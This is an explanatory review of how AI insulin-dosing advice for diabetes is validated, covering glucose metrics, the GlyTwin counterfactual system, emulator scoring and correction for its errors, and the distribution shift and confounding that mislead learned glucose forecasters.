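# Clinical validation of AI treatment recommendations for diabetes: simulators, trials, adherence and deployment

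## AI treatment advice for diabetes and how its effects are measured

Diabetes is a chronic condition in which glucose builds up in the blood because the body makes too little insulin or responds too weakly to it. People who treat diabetes with insulin have to work out doses several times a day, and software now helps. Some programs recommend a dose, a change to a meal or a better time for an injection, while others adjust an insulin pump directly. A growing number use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning methods that learn from data how to predict glucose or choose a treatment. Developers have tested many of these methods only on simulated patients, so it is unclear how well their advice works for people.

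The *IDF Diabetes Atlas* (International Diabetes Federation, 2025) estimates that 589 million adults aged 20 to 79 had diabetes in 2024. Over 90% of all cases are type 2, in which the body's cells stop responding fully to insulin and the pancreas eventually cannot make enough extra insulin to compensate. Many people control type 2 with diet, exercise and tablets, but others come to need insulin. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of US adults with type 2 needed insulin in 2022. In type 1, which affects about 9.5 million people, the immune system attacks the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so people with it must take insulin every day to survive.

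### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin treatment has two parts. Basal insulin is the background supply that holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. Bolus insulin is the dose a person takes for a meal or to bring down a high reading.

The bolus is harder to get right, mainly because insulin injected under the skin acts slowly. McGill and colleagues write that rapid-acting insulin can take up to 30 minutes to have a measurable effect and often stays in the body for up to five hours. Even the fastest injected product takes 40 to 45 minutes to reach its peak in the blood, according to *Nano-Amounts of Glucagon Premixed With Fast-Acting Insulin Lispro*. If someone injects at the first bite, their glucose will therefore often rise before the insulin takes effect, and may drop hours later because the insulin is still acting after the food has been absorbed. The usual advice is to inject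 15 to 20 minutes before eating, which requires knowing in advance what and when one will eat.

The right insulin dose can also change from day to day, even for the same meal. Exercise, illness, stress, hormonal cycles and the time of day alter how strongly a person responds to insulin, as Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. A fatty meal empties from the stomach more slowly, which delays the rise in glucose.

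Too much insulin usually causes harm sooner than too little. Too little leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels. The exception is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that can develop when a person with type 1 diabetes gets little or no insulin. Too much insulin can do harm the same afternoon by causing hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL, or 3.9 mmol/L). The American Diabetes Association, in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), divides hypoglycaemia into three levels. Level 1 runs from 70 down to 54 mg/dL. Level 2 is anything below 54, where the brain begins to run short of fuel and the person needs to act at once. Level 3 is an episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever the reading, and it can progress to seizure, coma or death. The usual remedy for too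 much insulin is to eat sugar in time, because an injected dose can't be taken back.

### A meal dose, worked through

Most people on mealtime insulin use some version of one formula, by hand or in an app:

Dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers glucose. Both differ between people, and a clinician usually sets and revises them at visits. Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier boluses that is still acting.

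For example, suppose a person has a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit of insulin, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and a target glucose of 120 mg/dL. Before dinner, their glucose is 200 mg/dL, one unit of insulin from an afternoon snack is still active, and they estimate that the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. They need 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units for the food and (200 − 120) ÷ 40 = 2 units to correct the high glucose. Subtracting the active unit gives a dose of 7 units.

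Now suppose the plate held only 40 grams of carbohydrate. The right dose was 5 units, and by the formula, the 2 extra units will lower glucose to 40 mg/dL, which is 80 below the target and well into level 2 hypoglycaemia. If the plate had held 80 grams, the dose would have been 2 units too small and left the person at about 200 mg/dL, which is too high but can be corrected later. Any system that recommends doses faces this difference in risk, which an average of its errors will not show.

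The formula also has no term for whether glucose is rising or falling, although a reading of 200 and falling requires less insulin than a reading of 200 and rising. Researchers have proposed several adjustments for this. Vettoretti and colleagues report that in a head-to-head comparison *in silico* (on a computer model, not people), no adjustment was best in every situation, and the ranking depended on conditions before the meal. Such gaps are one reason to try methods that learn from data.

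### Measuring whether treatment works

The long-established measure is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. It is especially useful because it is linked to patients' health decades later. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial randomly assigned people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. The intensive group averaged an HbA1c of about 7%, compared with 9% in the standard group, and its eye, kidney and nerve complications developed or progressed 50 to 76% less often. The American Diabetes Association therefore sets a goal of below 7% for many adults.

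HbA1c reflects average glucose, so it does not show how much glucose varies. A value of 7% corresponds to a mean of roughly 154 mg/dL, whether a person's glucose stays near that level all day or swings between 50 and 260 mg/dL. Anaemia, kidney failure, pregnancy and some inherited forms of haemoglobin can also distort the result.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) shows much of what average glucose leaves out. This worn sensor estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin, where the level lags somewhat behind that in the blood. Two measures calculated from its readings matter throughout the testing of dosing systems. Time in range is the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and the goal for most adults is above 70%. Time below range is the share under 70 mg/dL, and the goal is less than 4%, or just under an hour a day, with less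 than 1% under 54 mg/dL. For older adults, the American Diabetes Association relaxes the time in range goal to above 50% and tightens the time below range goal to less than 1%, or about 15 minutes a day. McGill and colleagues report that the 2026 edition of the association's standards keeps the main figures.

Time in range should be reported with time below range, because two dosing systems can have the same time in range but different amounts of low glucose. Suppose both keep people in range 72% of the time, but one leaves them above 180 mg/dL for the remaining 28%, while the other leaves them above it for 20% and below range for 8%, twice the recommended maximum. Time in range also has less evidence behind it than HbA1c. Two retrospective studies found that the measures are closely correlated, with 70% in range corresponding to an HbA1c of about 7%, but the trials that linked glucose to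 complications mostly predate modern sensors.

Severe hypoglycaemia is the outcome that patients most need to avoid, but it is hard to measure. McGill and colleagues cite 36 to 41 episodes per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes. At that rate, a three-month trial with 100 participants would have nine or ten episodes, too few to distinguish two treatments unless one were far more dangerous. Trials therefore rely on time below range instead. Hospital records miss most episodes. *Association of Cumulative Multimorbidity, Glycemic Control, and Medication Use* reports about 32 emergency visits and admissions for hypoglycaemia per 1,000 people with type 1 diabetes per year, roughly a tenth of the rate McGill and colleagues cite.

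Lowering glucose does not always benefit patients. ACCORD, a large trial in type 2 diabetes, tested treatment aimed at near-normal glucose in older patients with heart disease or several risk factors for it. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years because more people in that group had died. The American Diabetes Association's concerns about the intensive regimen include frequent hypoglycaemia, rapid escalation, early large doses of insulin and weight gain, though it adds that the relationship between hypoglycaemia and the deaths was not straightforward.

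### Who can stop a wrong dose

A decision support system is software that recommends a treatment for a patient or clinician to carry out. When the advice goes directly to the patient, such as an insulin bolus proposed by an app, the patient is the last check on it. They can decline a dose that looks wrong, such as 12 units for a sandwich, but they may be less likely to catch an error if they are tired, alone, or using the app because they don't trust their own arithmetic.

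Other systems advise the clinician. Advisor Pro, from DreaMed Diabetes, analyses a patient's data and proposes changes to settings such as the carbohydrate ratio. Vettoretti and colleagues note that a clinician has to approve the changes before the patient receives them. An error the clinician misses affects every meal until someone reviews the settings again. If the person in the example above had a ratio of 8 instead of 10, the dose for the food in each 60-gram meal would be 7.5 units instead of 6. The effect of both kinds of advice also depends on adherence, the extent to which patients or clinicians follow the system's recommendations.

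In automated insulin delivery, a pump adjusts insulin from CGM readings without anyone approving each adjustment. The user can suspend the pump or eat something when an alarm sounds, but safety otherwise depends on limits in the software. Most systems on the market are hybrids, in which the user still enters the carbohydrate and starts the mealtime bolus. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* attributes this to the slow onset of current insulins, which act too late if the pump waits for the sensor to detect the rise in glucose from a meal. Hybrid systems therefore still rely on the user's carbohydrate estimate, and a wrong estimate can cause a wrong dose.

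### How software arrives at a recommendation

The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as the dose formula. *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), a one-page version of American Diabetes Association guidance, gives another rule for basal insulin. The patient starts at 10 units a day, adds 2 units every 3 days until fasting glucose reaches its target, and cuts the dose by 10 to 20% after an episode of low glucose with no clear cause. Anyone can check such rules by hand, but they use very little of the data a glucose sensor records.

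A fitted physiological model is a set of equations for how glucose, insulin and food interact, with constants that software tunes to one patient's data. The software then tries candidate doses in the equations and picks the one with the best predicted glucose. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* that these models are interpretable and relatively safe to extrapolate, but that the constants are hard to estimate for an individual, especially in type 2 diabetes, where patients differ so much.

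In reinforcement learning, a program learns which doses to choose instead of following a prescribed dosing rule. It receives a numerical reward when glucose stays in range and a penalty when it does not, and it gradually shifts towards the choices that led to higher rewards. A program that learns this way from scratch makes bad choices early on, which is acceptable only with simulated patients. Some versions learn from stored patient data instead.

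Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to a patient's inputs that would turn a bad predicted outcome into a good one. If a model predicts that glucose will rise above 180 mg/dL after lunch, for example, the change might be 15 grams less carbohydrate or one more unit of insulin. GlyTwin, a research system for type 1 diabetes, generates its advice this way.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate advice as text. They can use a patient's written account of the day, which the other methods mostly cannot. Sun and colleagues describe a framework that pairs a language model with a digital twin, a computer replica kept up to date with real data, to combine knowledge held in text with sensor readings. Unless developers connect a language model to a dose calculator or a glucose model, the numbers in its answers are not calculated from an equation.

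These approaches can be combined. Vettoretti and colleagues describe a neural network that corrects only the glucose value entered into the standard formula, leaving the formula itself unchanged. They trained and tested it on virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical testing.

### The kinds of evidence

A claim that a system "improves glucose control" can rest on very different grounds. In the rough order in which a developer meets them, these are:

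1. A score on a learned emulator, which is a statistical model, trained on patient records, that predicts how a patient would respond to a treatment. Does this model predict better glucose if the patient follows the recommendation?
2. A run on a physiological simulator, a set of equations for glucose, insulin and meals with virtual patients to try them on. Do the doses keep glucose in range when the equations of the body, meal errors included, are ones the tester has chosen?
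3. A comparison with past records. How do the recommendations differ from what clinicians actually prescribed, and how did patients fare whose treatment happened to match them?
4. A feasibility trial, a small early human study of safety and practicability, often without a control group. Can people use the system for days or weeks without obvious harm?
5. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system. Do people who receive it end up with better glucose than similar people who do not?
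6. Monitoring in use. Does the benefit hold up, and do rare harms appear, once ordinary patients and clinics have the system for years?

Most published studies test AI treatment advice only on simulated patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (Panagiotou, Strømmen and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 21 studies, nearly all of reinforcement learning. Eighteen used only simulated patients, one used a dataset of patient records, and two included clinical data, one from 16 patients and the other from 23. The simulation studies all reported better time in range than a baseline method, often a standard bolus calculator with a fixed basal dose. However, they used no common set of meals or benchmark, so the algorithms cannot be ranked by their published scores.

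## How a learned emulator scores a recommendation

GlyTwin, the research system that searches for small changes to a meal or dose, gives advice about meals that people have already eaten. In *GlyTwin*, Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues (2025), from Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic, used pump records from people with type 1 diabetes to find meals that had sent glucose too high, then computed what each person could have done differently. Because those meals could not be repeated with the changes, the team trained a separate model, the learned emulator, to predict glucose after the altered meals. The emulator predicted normal glucose for 85.8% of the recommendations, but this figure is not a measured success rate. The first version of the paper, posted in April 2025, had 21 patients. The later revision has 50 patients and an extra test, and it makes more cautious claims about what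 the emulator can establish.

### From pump logs to a table of meals

All 50 participants attended the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between December 2023 and April 2024 and wore a Tandem insulin pump and a Dexcom glucose sensor. Together these devices form an automated insulin delivery system, which can add correction boluses by itself. Each person contributed about 26 days of records. Their diabetes was already fairly well controlled, with a mean HbA1c of 6.7%, and 47 of the 50 were White, so the data include little about people who struggle most with their glucose. *AZT1D* (Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 25 people from the same clinic and period.

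The GlyTwin team turned the logs into a table with one row per meal, 2,672 in all. Each row has 11 features, which are the inputs to the model. Four describe the person: age, sex, ethnicity and HbA1c. The other seven describe the meal:

- carbohydrate in grams
- total bolus insulin
- the time between bolus and meal
- the pump's mode (regular, sleep or exercise)
- basal insulin over the previous 90 minutes
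- glucose at the start of the meal
- how fast glucose was rising or falling beforehand

The outcome takes one of two values, high (1,220 meals) or normal (1,452 meals), where high means above 180 mg/dL.

The team trained a neural network on 2,328 meals from 43 people to predict the outcome from the 11 features. It was right on 82.6% of the remaining 344 meals, which came from the other seven people. It classified 92% of the normal meals correctly but only 70% of the high ones. The team also used these held-out meals to choose the network's settings, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy slightly.

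### How the search changes a meal

GlyTwin may alter four of the features: carbohydrate, total bolus, bolus timing and glucose at the start of the meal. It can't inject glucose-lowering time into someone's day, of course, so a change to the last of these means waiting to eat until glucose has fallen. Arefeen and colleagues define the best recommendation as the altered meal X* that minimises

CE(f(X*), normal) + (1 − R) ⊙ |X* − X₀| + d(X*, X)

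Here X₀ is the meal as the person ate it and f is the neural network. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives normal glucose a high probability. The second term penalises large changes, and R holds a preference between 0 and 1 for each feature. Someone who refuses to eat less carbohydrate sets R to 0 for that feature, and any change to it then receives the full penalty. The third term is a distance that is smaller for plausible meals, meaning those close to meals in the data.

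The software does not solve this equation directly. It approximates a solution one step at a time:

1. For each of the four features, try a small step (5 grams, half a unit, 5 minutes or 10 mg/dL) and record how much the predicted probability of normal glucose changes.
2. Add the patient's and the physician's preference weights to the size of that change, and pick the feature with the highest total.
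3. Move that feature one step in whichever direction raises the probability.
4. Repeat until the probability reaches 0.6, progress stalls or the search has run for 400 rounds.

Each feature has a minimum and a maximum. For most features, these limits come from the person's own records. For glucose at the start of the meal, they are 100 and 170 mg/dL. Within the limits, the direction of each change depends entirely on what the network has learned. If later boluses were associated with normal glucose in the training data, for whatever reason, the search will recommend later boluses.

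GlyTwin sometimes recommended delaying the bolus, although the usual advice is to inject well before eating. Among 130 recommendations, 23 delayed the bolus by 5 or 10 minutes, 78 moved it earlier and 29 left its timing alone. Arefeen and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that the delays help avoid insulin stacking, in which doses taken close together overlap, because the delays occurred mostly at meals where people had stacked doses. They also built a second version of GlyTwin that can only move boluses earlier.

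Arefeen and colleagues give the example of a 67-year-old they call Rachel, who took 4.1 units of insulin for a meal with 41 grams of carbohydrate. Her glucose was 113 mg/dL when she started eating and then rose too high. GlyTwin recommended 7.69 units, nearly double the dose, and a starting glucose of 100 mg/dL. Neither number is a whole number of search steps from her original value, which suggests that the search pushed both features to their limits.

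The example does not give her peak glucose, which determines whether the extra 3.6 units would have been safe. If one unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, as in the worked dose above, the extra insulin would bring a peak of 250 mg/dL down to about 106, which is fine, but a peak of 190 down to about 46, which is level 2 hypoglycaemia.

### What the three scores measure

Arefeen and colleagues checked the recommendations in three ways and compared GlyTwin with four existing counterfactual methods, called DiCE, NICE, CFNOW and Optbinning.

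| Method | Learned emulator | Nearest neighbours | LoopInsighT1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlyTwin | 85.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| GlyTwin, earlier boluses only | 85.8% | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| DiCE | 85.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| NICE | 78.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| CFNOW | 70.2% | 55.7% | 76.9% |
| Optbinning | 20.0% | 16.9% | 43.8% |

The emulator's score, which the paper calls validity, is the share of recommendations for which the emulator predicts normal glucose. The emulator uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and its predictions were correct for 80.2% of real test meals. The search uses a different model, so a recommendation that relies on a quirk of the search's network is less likely to pass. But both models learned from the same kind of records, so they can make the same mistakes.

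For the nearest-neighbour score, the software finds the seven recorded meals most similar to the altered one and takes a majority vote of their outcomes. The paper's abstract describes the result as 87.3% "effectiveness in preventing hyperglycemia". That wording is generous, because the vote uses real outcomes from other meals, where people chose the doses for their own reasons and nobody followed a GlyTwin recommendation.

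On LoopInsighT1, a physiological simulator, a recommendation passes if simulated glucose stays in the target range, so a simulated low should count as a failure. In the other two tests, a low can't count as a failure. The paper gives only the overall figure and doesn't show how many failures were due to high glucose and how many to low glucose.

GlyTwin's lead over DiCE on the emulator is 0.6 percentage points, or less than one recommendation in 130. Pass rates also varied widely between patients, which the average doesn't show. Only 48% of the 27 recommendations for people aged 40 to 47 passed, compared with all of those for people aged 48 to 63. The test group had seven people, so the age band with the lowest pass rate may well be a single person.

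The score also depends heavily on how the test is set up. In the first version of the paper, Arefeen and colleagues reported 76.6% for GlyTwin and 70.3% for DiCE, using an emulator that was almost exactly as accurate on real meals (80.1%) as the one in the revision. In the revision, DiCE scored 15 points higher and Optbinning fell from 61% to 20%. The patients, the number of meals and the emulator's settings had all changed, so it is hard to say which was responsible. The developer can also raise the score directly. When the team made the search continue to a predicted probability of 0.75 instead of 0.6, validity rose to about 90%, but the recommended changes to the meal were larger.

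### Correcting for the emulator's errors

An emulator that is wrong about a fifth of real meals will be wrong about some recommendations too. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and they have a standard correction for it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Applied to GlyTwin, it needs four quantities:

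- p, the share of recommendations that would truly lead to normal glucose
- q, the share that the emulator classes as normal
- a, the emulator's accuracy on truly normal meals
- b, its accuracy on truly high meals

The emulator's "normal" verdicts are a mixture of correct ones and high meals that slipped through:

q = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives

p = (q + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

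The simplest assumption is that the emulator is equally accurate on both classes, at its overall rate of 80.2%. Then p = (0.858 + 0.802 − 1) ÷ (0.802 + 0.802 − 1) = 0.660 ÷ 0.604, or about 109%, which is impossible. If the emulator classed only 80.2% of truly normal meals as normal, it could not pass 85.8% of the recommendations, even if every one worked. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result above 100% means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score. Either the rates are wrong, or they do not carry over from the sample used to measure them.

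The assumption of equal accuracy is wrong here. The supplement to the GlyTwin paper reports that the emulator is 90.7% accurate on normal meals and 80.7% accurate on high ones, which gives a corrected success rate of about 93%. But these two figures are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. On a test set of 194 normal and 150 high meals, they would give an overall accuracy of 86%, while the paper reports 80.2%. If the emulator were correct on 176 of the normal meals and 100 of the high ones, its overall accuracy would match the reported figure, and the corrected success rate would be about 91%.

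Neither result is precise. Dividing by a + b − 1 magnifies random error, and the standard error of the 93% is about 5 points under the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues. The 95% interval would run from roughly 83% to past 100%, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the 130 recommendations as independent when they come from only seven people. The paper's margin of 0.4 points on the 85.8% reflects variation across four repeated runs, not differences between patients.

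This arithmetic assumes that the emulator makes errors on recommendations as often as it does on ordinary meals, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If the reported score is still 85.8% and accuracy on normal outcomes is still 90.7%, but the emulator passes 60% of the recommendations that would fail, instead of the 19% implied by the supplement, the true success rate is 84%. If it passes 80% of them, the true rate is 54%.

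Comparisons between methods can also be misleading if the emulator is more accurate for one method than for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when a language model grades the answers of two systems, using one set of error rates for both can badly distort the comparison if the judge's accuracy differs between them. GlyTwin changes an average of 2.6 features per recommendation and DiCE changes 1.7, so the emulator may not be equally accurate on both.

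### Why recommendations are harder to judge than ordinary meals

An emulator is likely to make more errors on GlyTwin's recommendations than on ordinary meals. Many ordinary meals are easy to classify, such as a small snack with plenty of insulin. GlyTwin's search starts from a meal that the network classifies as high and stops soon after the prediction changes to normal, so its recommendations tend to be near the boundary between the two classes, where classifiers are least reliable. The network also predicts a normal result for every recommendation, so it has misclassified any that would fail in practice. An emulator trained on similar data has a fair chance of misclassifying those too.

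Computer scientists know this problem from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that the same method can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. One of the two differences between them is their relationship to the true answer. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. The GlyTwin paper describes its goal as finding the smallest "adversarial perturbation" that changes the predicted class. Whether 7.69 units was good advice for Rachel or an adversarial example depends on how her glucose would actually have responded.

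In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) tested how often counterfactual advice of this kind changes the real outcome. In one of their examples, a model screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops would change the prediction but not the infection. They ran several methods on artificial and partly artificial data for which they knew the true causes, and counterfactual advice reliably changed the model's prediction. But when the model relied on effects of the outcome, as in the Covid example, the real outcome improved in almost no cases.

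GlyTwin is in a better position because carbohydrate and insulin do cause changes in glucose. König and colleagues also found that advice tailored to one model seldom met the target under other models trained on the same data, whereas most of GlyTwin's recommendations met it under a second model. But even when every feature was a true cause, König and colleagues found that advice that only had to reach a predicted probability of 0.5 improved the real outcome about half the time. A search that stops at 0.6 should therefore succeed in somewhat more than 60% of cases, since the last step often overshoots the target, but only if the network's probabilities are accurate for altered meals, and they may not be. The emulator's score still counts a recommendation with a 60% chance of working as a full success.

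Changing one feature in real life can also change the others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that advice read straight off the nearest counterfactual can be inefficient or impossible to follow, because the search ignores an action's further effects. GlyTwin can set glucose and the time between bolus and meal separately, but Rachel can't, because injecting and then waiting for her glucose to reach 100 mg/dL also changes the time between bolus and meal.

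### What the meal records leave out

The most serious omission is low glucose. The emulator predicts only high or normal glucose, so it cannot flag a dose as too large. The search does not check for lows either, and it penalises extra insulin only because it favours small changes. Relabelling the data to include lows would not fully solve this, because the software looks for the glucose peak within two hours of the mealtime bolus. Rapid-acting insulin can work for five hours, so a low caused by the dose may occur after the record of the meal has ended. Lows were also rare, which leaves few examples to learn from. Among people aged 65 and over in the public dataset, Khamesian and colleagues found that hypoglycaemia never took up more than 1.3% of the time in any quarter of the day.

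The pump records when someone took a bolus but not when they ate, so the team estimated each meal time by finding the glucose peak and subtracting 72 minutes. That figure comes from an earlier study in which the time to peak varied by about 23 minutes either way. If someone takes a bolus at noon and their glucose peaks at 1:30 pm, the software puts the meal at 12:18, 18 minutes after the bolus. If their glucose actually took 95 minutes to peak, they ate at 11:55 and took the bolus 5 minutes late. This 23-minute error is larger than many of the timing changes GlyTwin recommends. It also affects the starting glucose, its slope and the basal total, which the software takes from the estimated meal time.

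Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that automatic adjustments by the pump can shift the peak further. They argue that a system for daily life has to cope with uncertain meal times, and they plan to use a dataset with recorded meal times. However, a system that copes with wrong meal times in use could still give wrong advice if it learned the effect of timing from wrong times.

The total bolus is also hard to use as a recommendation. It includes all bolus insulin from the start of the meal, or from the mealtime bolus if that came first, until the glucose peak. If someone takes 4 units for lunch and the pump adds 1.5 more as glucose climbs, the table shows 5.5 units and a high outcome, although part of that insulin was a response to the rise. A recommended total is therefore unclear as an instruction, because the person has to choose a dose before eating, without knowing what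 the pump will add. The public dataset labels each bolus as standard, correction or automatic, and records how much of it was for food, so a later version could separate them.

GlyTwin also ignores insulin still active from earlier boluses, which the usual dose formula subtracts. If two people have the same meals and glucose but one took 3 units of insulin an hour ago, they can still have identical rows in the table and receive the same advice. Arefeen and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that the system sets no maximum bolus or minimum interval between doses and has no information about exercise. They plan to add active insulin and activity data.

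In the first version of their paper, Arefeen and colleagues wrote that the emulator imitated the effect of a recommendation "with reasonable confidence" because it had learned from data with the same distribution. In the revision, they say that similar data do not guarantee realistic physiology, especially when a recommendation goes beyond what people commonly do, and that the emulator shows only "predictive consistency". They therefore added LoopInsighT1, whose equations represent how insulin and carbohydrate act in the body. They still regard the lack of clinical testing as GlyTwin's main limitation, and note that neither model accounts for whether people would follow the advice.

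## Why a learned emulator can misjudge an untried treatment

An emulator can predict glucose accurately for the doses people usually take and still be wrong about what would happen if those doses changed. GlyTwin's emulator, for example, learned what tends to follow a given meal and dose under usual care, but it has to score changes that nobody made.

The behaviour policy is the way people chose treatment when the data were recorded. A system that recommends something new departs from that policy by design. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

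### When the dose always follows the meal

Suppose everyone in a dataset takes exactly one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and never takes a correction dose. Suppose also that each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40:

change in glucose = 4 × carbohydrate − 40 × insulin

Since insulin is always carbohydrate ÷ 10, the two terms cancel, and glucose ends every meal where it started. A model in which neither food nor insulin affects glucose fits these data as well as the true equation does. So does a model in which food lowers glucose and insulin raises it. Recording more meals dosed by the same rule would not show which model is right.

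The three models make different predictions only when someone departs from the usual dose. If a person eats 60 grams and takes 8 units instead of 6, glucose falls by 80 mg/dL under the true equation, stays the same under the no-effect model, and rises by 80 under the reversed model. Someone who started at 120 mg/dL would drop to 40, but an emulator that had learned the no-effect model would predict a normal level of 120.

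Real data are less extreme because people forget doses, misjudge meals and correct high readings. But some of this variation doesn't appear in the records. If someone enters 60 grams of carbohydrate for a meal that contains 80, the pump log shows 60 grams and a matching 6 units of insulin.

### When glucose prompts the dose

Correction doses break the link between insulin and carbohydrate, but they introduce confounding, where something affects both the treatment and the outcome. When the reason for treating someone is also a sign of a worse outcome, this is called confounding by indication.

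Suppose a person sometimes has a 30-gram snack before a 60-gram lunch and does not record it. On those days their glucose is already rising at lunch, so they take 8 units of insulin instead of 6. With the same effects as before, the snack adds 120 mg/dL and the 2 extra units remove 80, so their glucose ends up 40 mg/dL higher than after other lunches. A model trained only on the recorded lunches and doses will learn that 2 extra units raise glucose by 40 mg/dL.

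Including the glucose trend before the meal, as GlyTwin does, would help in this case. It would not help if someone took less insulin because they were about to go running, unless the data also included the run.

Isaac and Patel (2026), in *SSMCGM-Stream*, used data from 497 people with type 1 diabetes to forecast glucose. Their model's three-hour forecasts were off by an average of 27 mg/dL, about as accurate as the best alternative they tested. But when they simulated a dose of insulin, predicted glucose rose before it fell. They warn against reading this as a causal effect, because people took correction boluses on their own in only about a third of cases. They also connected the forecaster to a language model that gives advice, with a filter that rejects numbers the forecaster did not supply but cannot detect errors in the forecaster itself.

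*SSM-CGM*, a 2025 paper on a similar forecaster, lists the assumptions needed to treat a forecast as the effect of a changed treatment. *SSM-CGM* (2025) names three:

- **Consistency:** if the planned treatment is the one the person actually received, the outcome under the plan is the one observed.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the treatment and later glucose.
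- **Positivity:** people in each situation sometimes received each of the treatments under comparison.

The unrecorded snack violates the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and a fixed ratio of insulin to carbohydrate violates positivity. Researchers can check positivity by looking for gaps in the data. But Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every confounder, so that judgement depends on clinical knowledge.

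### A more accurate forecaster that chose worse doses

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the more accurate of two forecasters would also choose better doses. The study used 10 virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator. Because a simulator can repeat the same meal with a different dose, the team could measure forecast errors for doses that nobody had taken.

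They first generated 100 days of ordinary treatment for each virtual adult. The dose followed the usual formula, but the carbohydrate estimate was randomly off by up to 20%, and the bolus came up to 15 minutes before or after the meal. They then trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network designed for sequences, on 70 of the days and kept 15 for testing. The other forecaster came from Loop, an open-source automated insulin delivery system. It calculates the effects of carbohydrate and insulin separately, using rules based on physiology.

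The team then used each forecaster to choose mealtime boluses. At every meal, the software drew 50 random doses, forecast four hours of glucose for each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. Many of the random doses were far too large or too small for the meal, so they were unlike anything in the training data.

| | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute error, ordinary treatment | 11.57 mg/dL | 18.46 mg/dL |
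| 30-minute error, candidate doses | 20.69 mg/dL | 23.98 mg/dL |
| Four-hour error, candidate doses | 54.06 mg/dL | 49.91 mg/dL |
| Four-hour error, familiar carbohydrate–insulin pairs | 22.73 mg/dL | 48.69 mg/dL |
| Four-hour error, unfamiliar pairs | 62.83 mg/dL | 50.40 mg/dL |
| Median time in range | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Median time below range | 4.3% | 2.6% |

The LSTM was clearly more accurate than Loop under ordinary treatment, but using it led to about two hours less time in range per day and more low glucose. Its four-hour prediction error nearly tripled on unfamiliar pairs of meal and dose, while Loop's barely changed. Loop was not especially accurate on familiar or unfamiliar pairs, but its errors did not depend much on whether the dose suited the meal.

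Lee and colleagues also gave the virtual adults carbohydrate or insulin alone. The LSTM underestimated the rise from carbohydrate and predicted that insulin would raise glucose. Random errors in the carbohydrate estimates had not been enough for the model to learn the two effects separately.

They still expect learned forecasters to do better than rule-based ones eventually, if developers train and select them to predict the separate effects of food and insulin. The experiment used only virtual adults and one method of choosing doses. The problem may also be smaller in data from automated insulin delivery, where insulin follows carbohydrate less closely. But automated pumps give more insulin when glucose rises, so their data can still be confounded by indication.

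### Why a search finds the emulator's mistakes

When software uses an emulator to choose a treatment, the emulator's average error understates the risk. The software picks the option with the best predicted outcome, and an option can rank first because it is good or because the emulator overestimates its benefit.

Suppose 50 candidate doses would all lead to the same glucose, and the emulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. If the errors are independent, the dose with the best prediction will on average look about 45 mg/dL better than it is. In practice, similar doses have similar errors, which reduces this effect. But errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar doses, so these doses are more likely to be ranked best by mistake.

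Gottesman and colleagues saw this in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the records contained little evidence against minimal treatment. The model trained on the same records also overestimated the benefit of the program's policy, scoring it at about 70. The clinicians' actual results scored about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50. A score of 70 would require no deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

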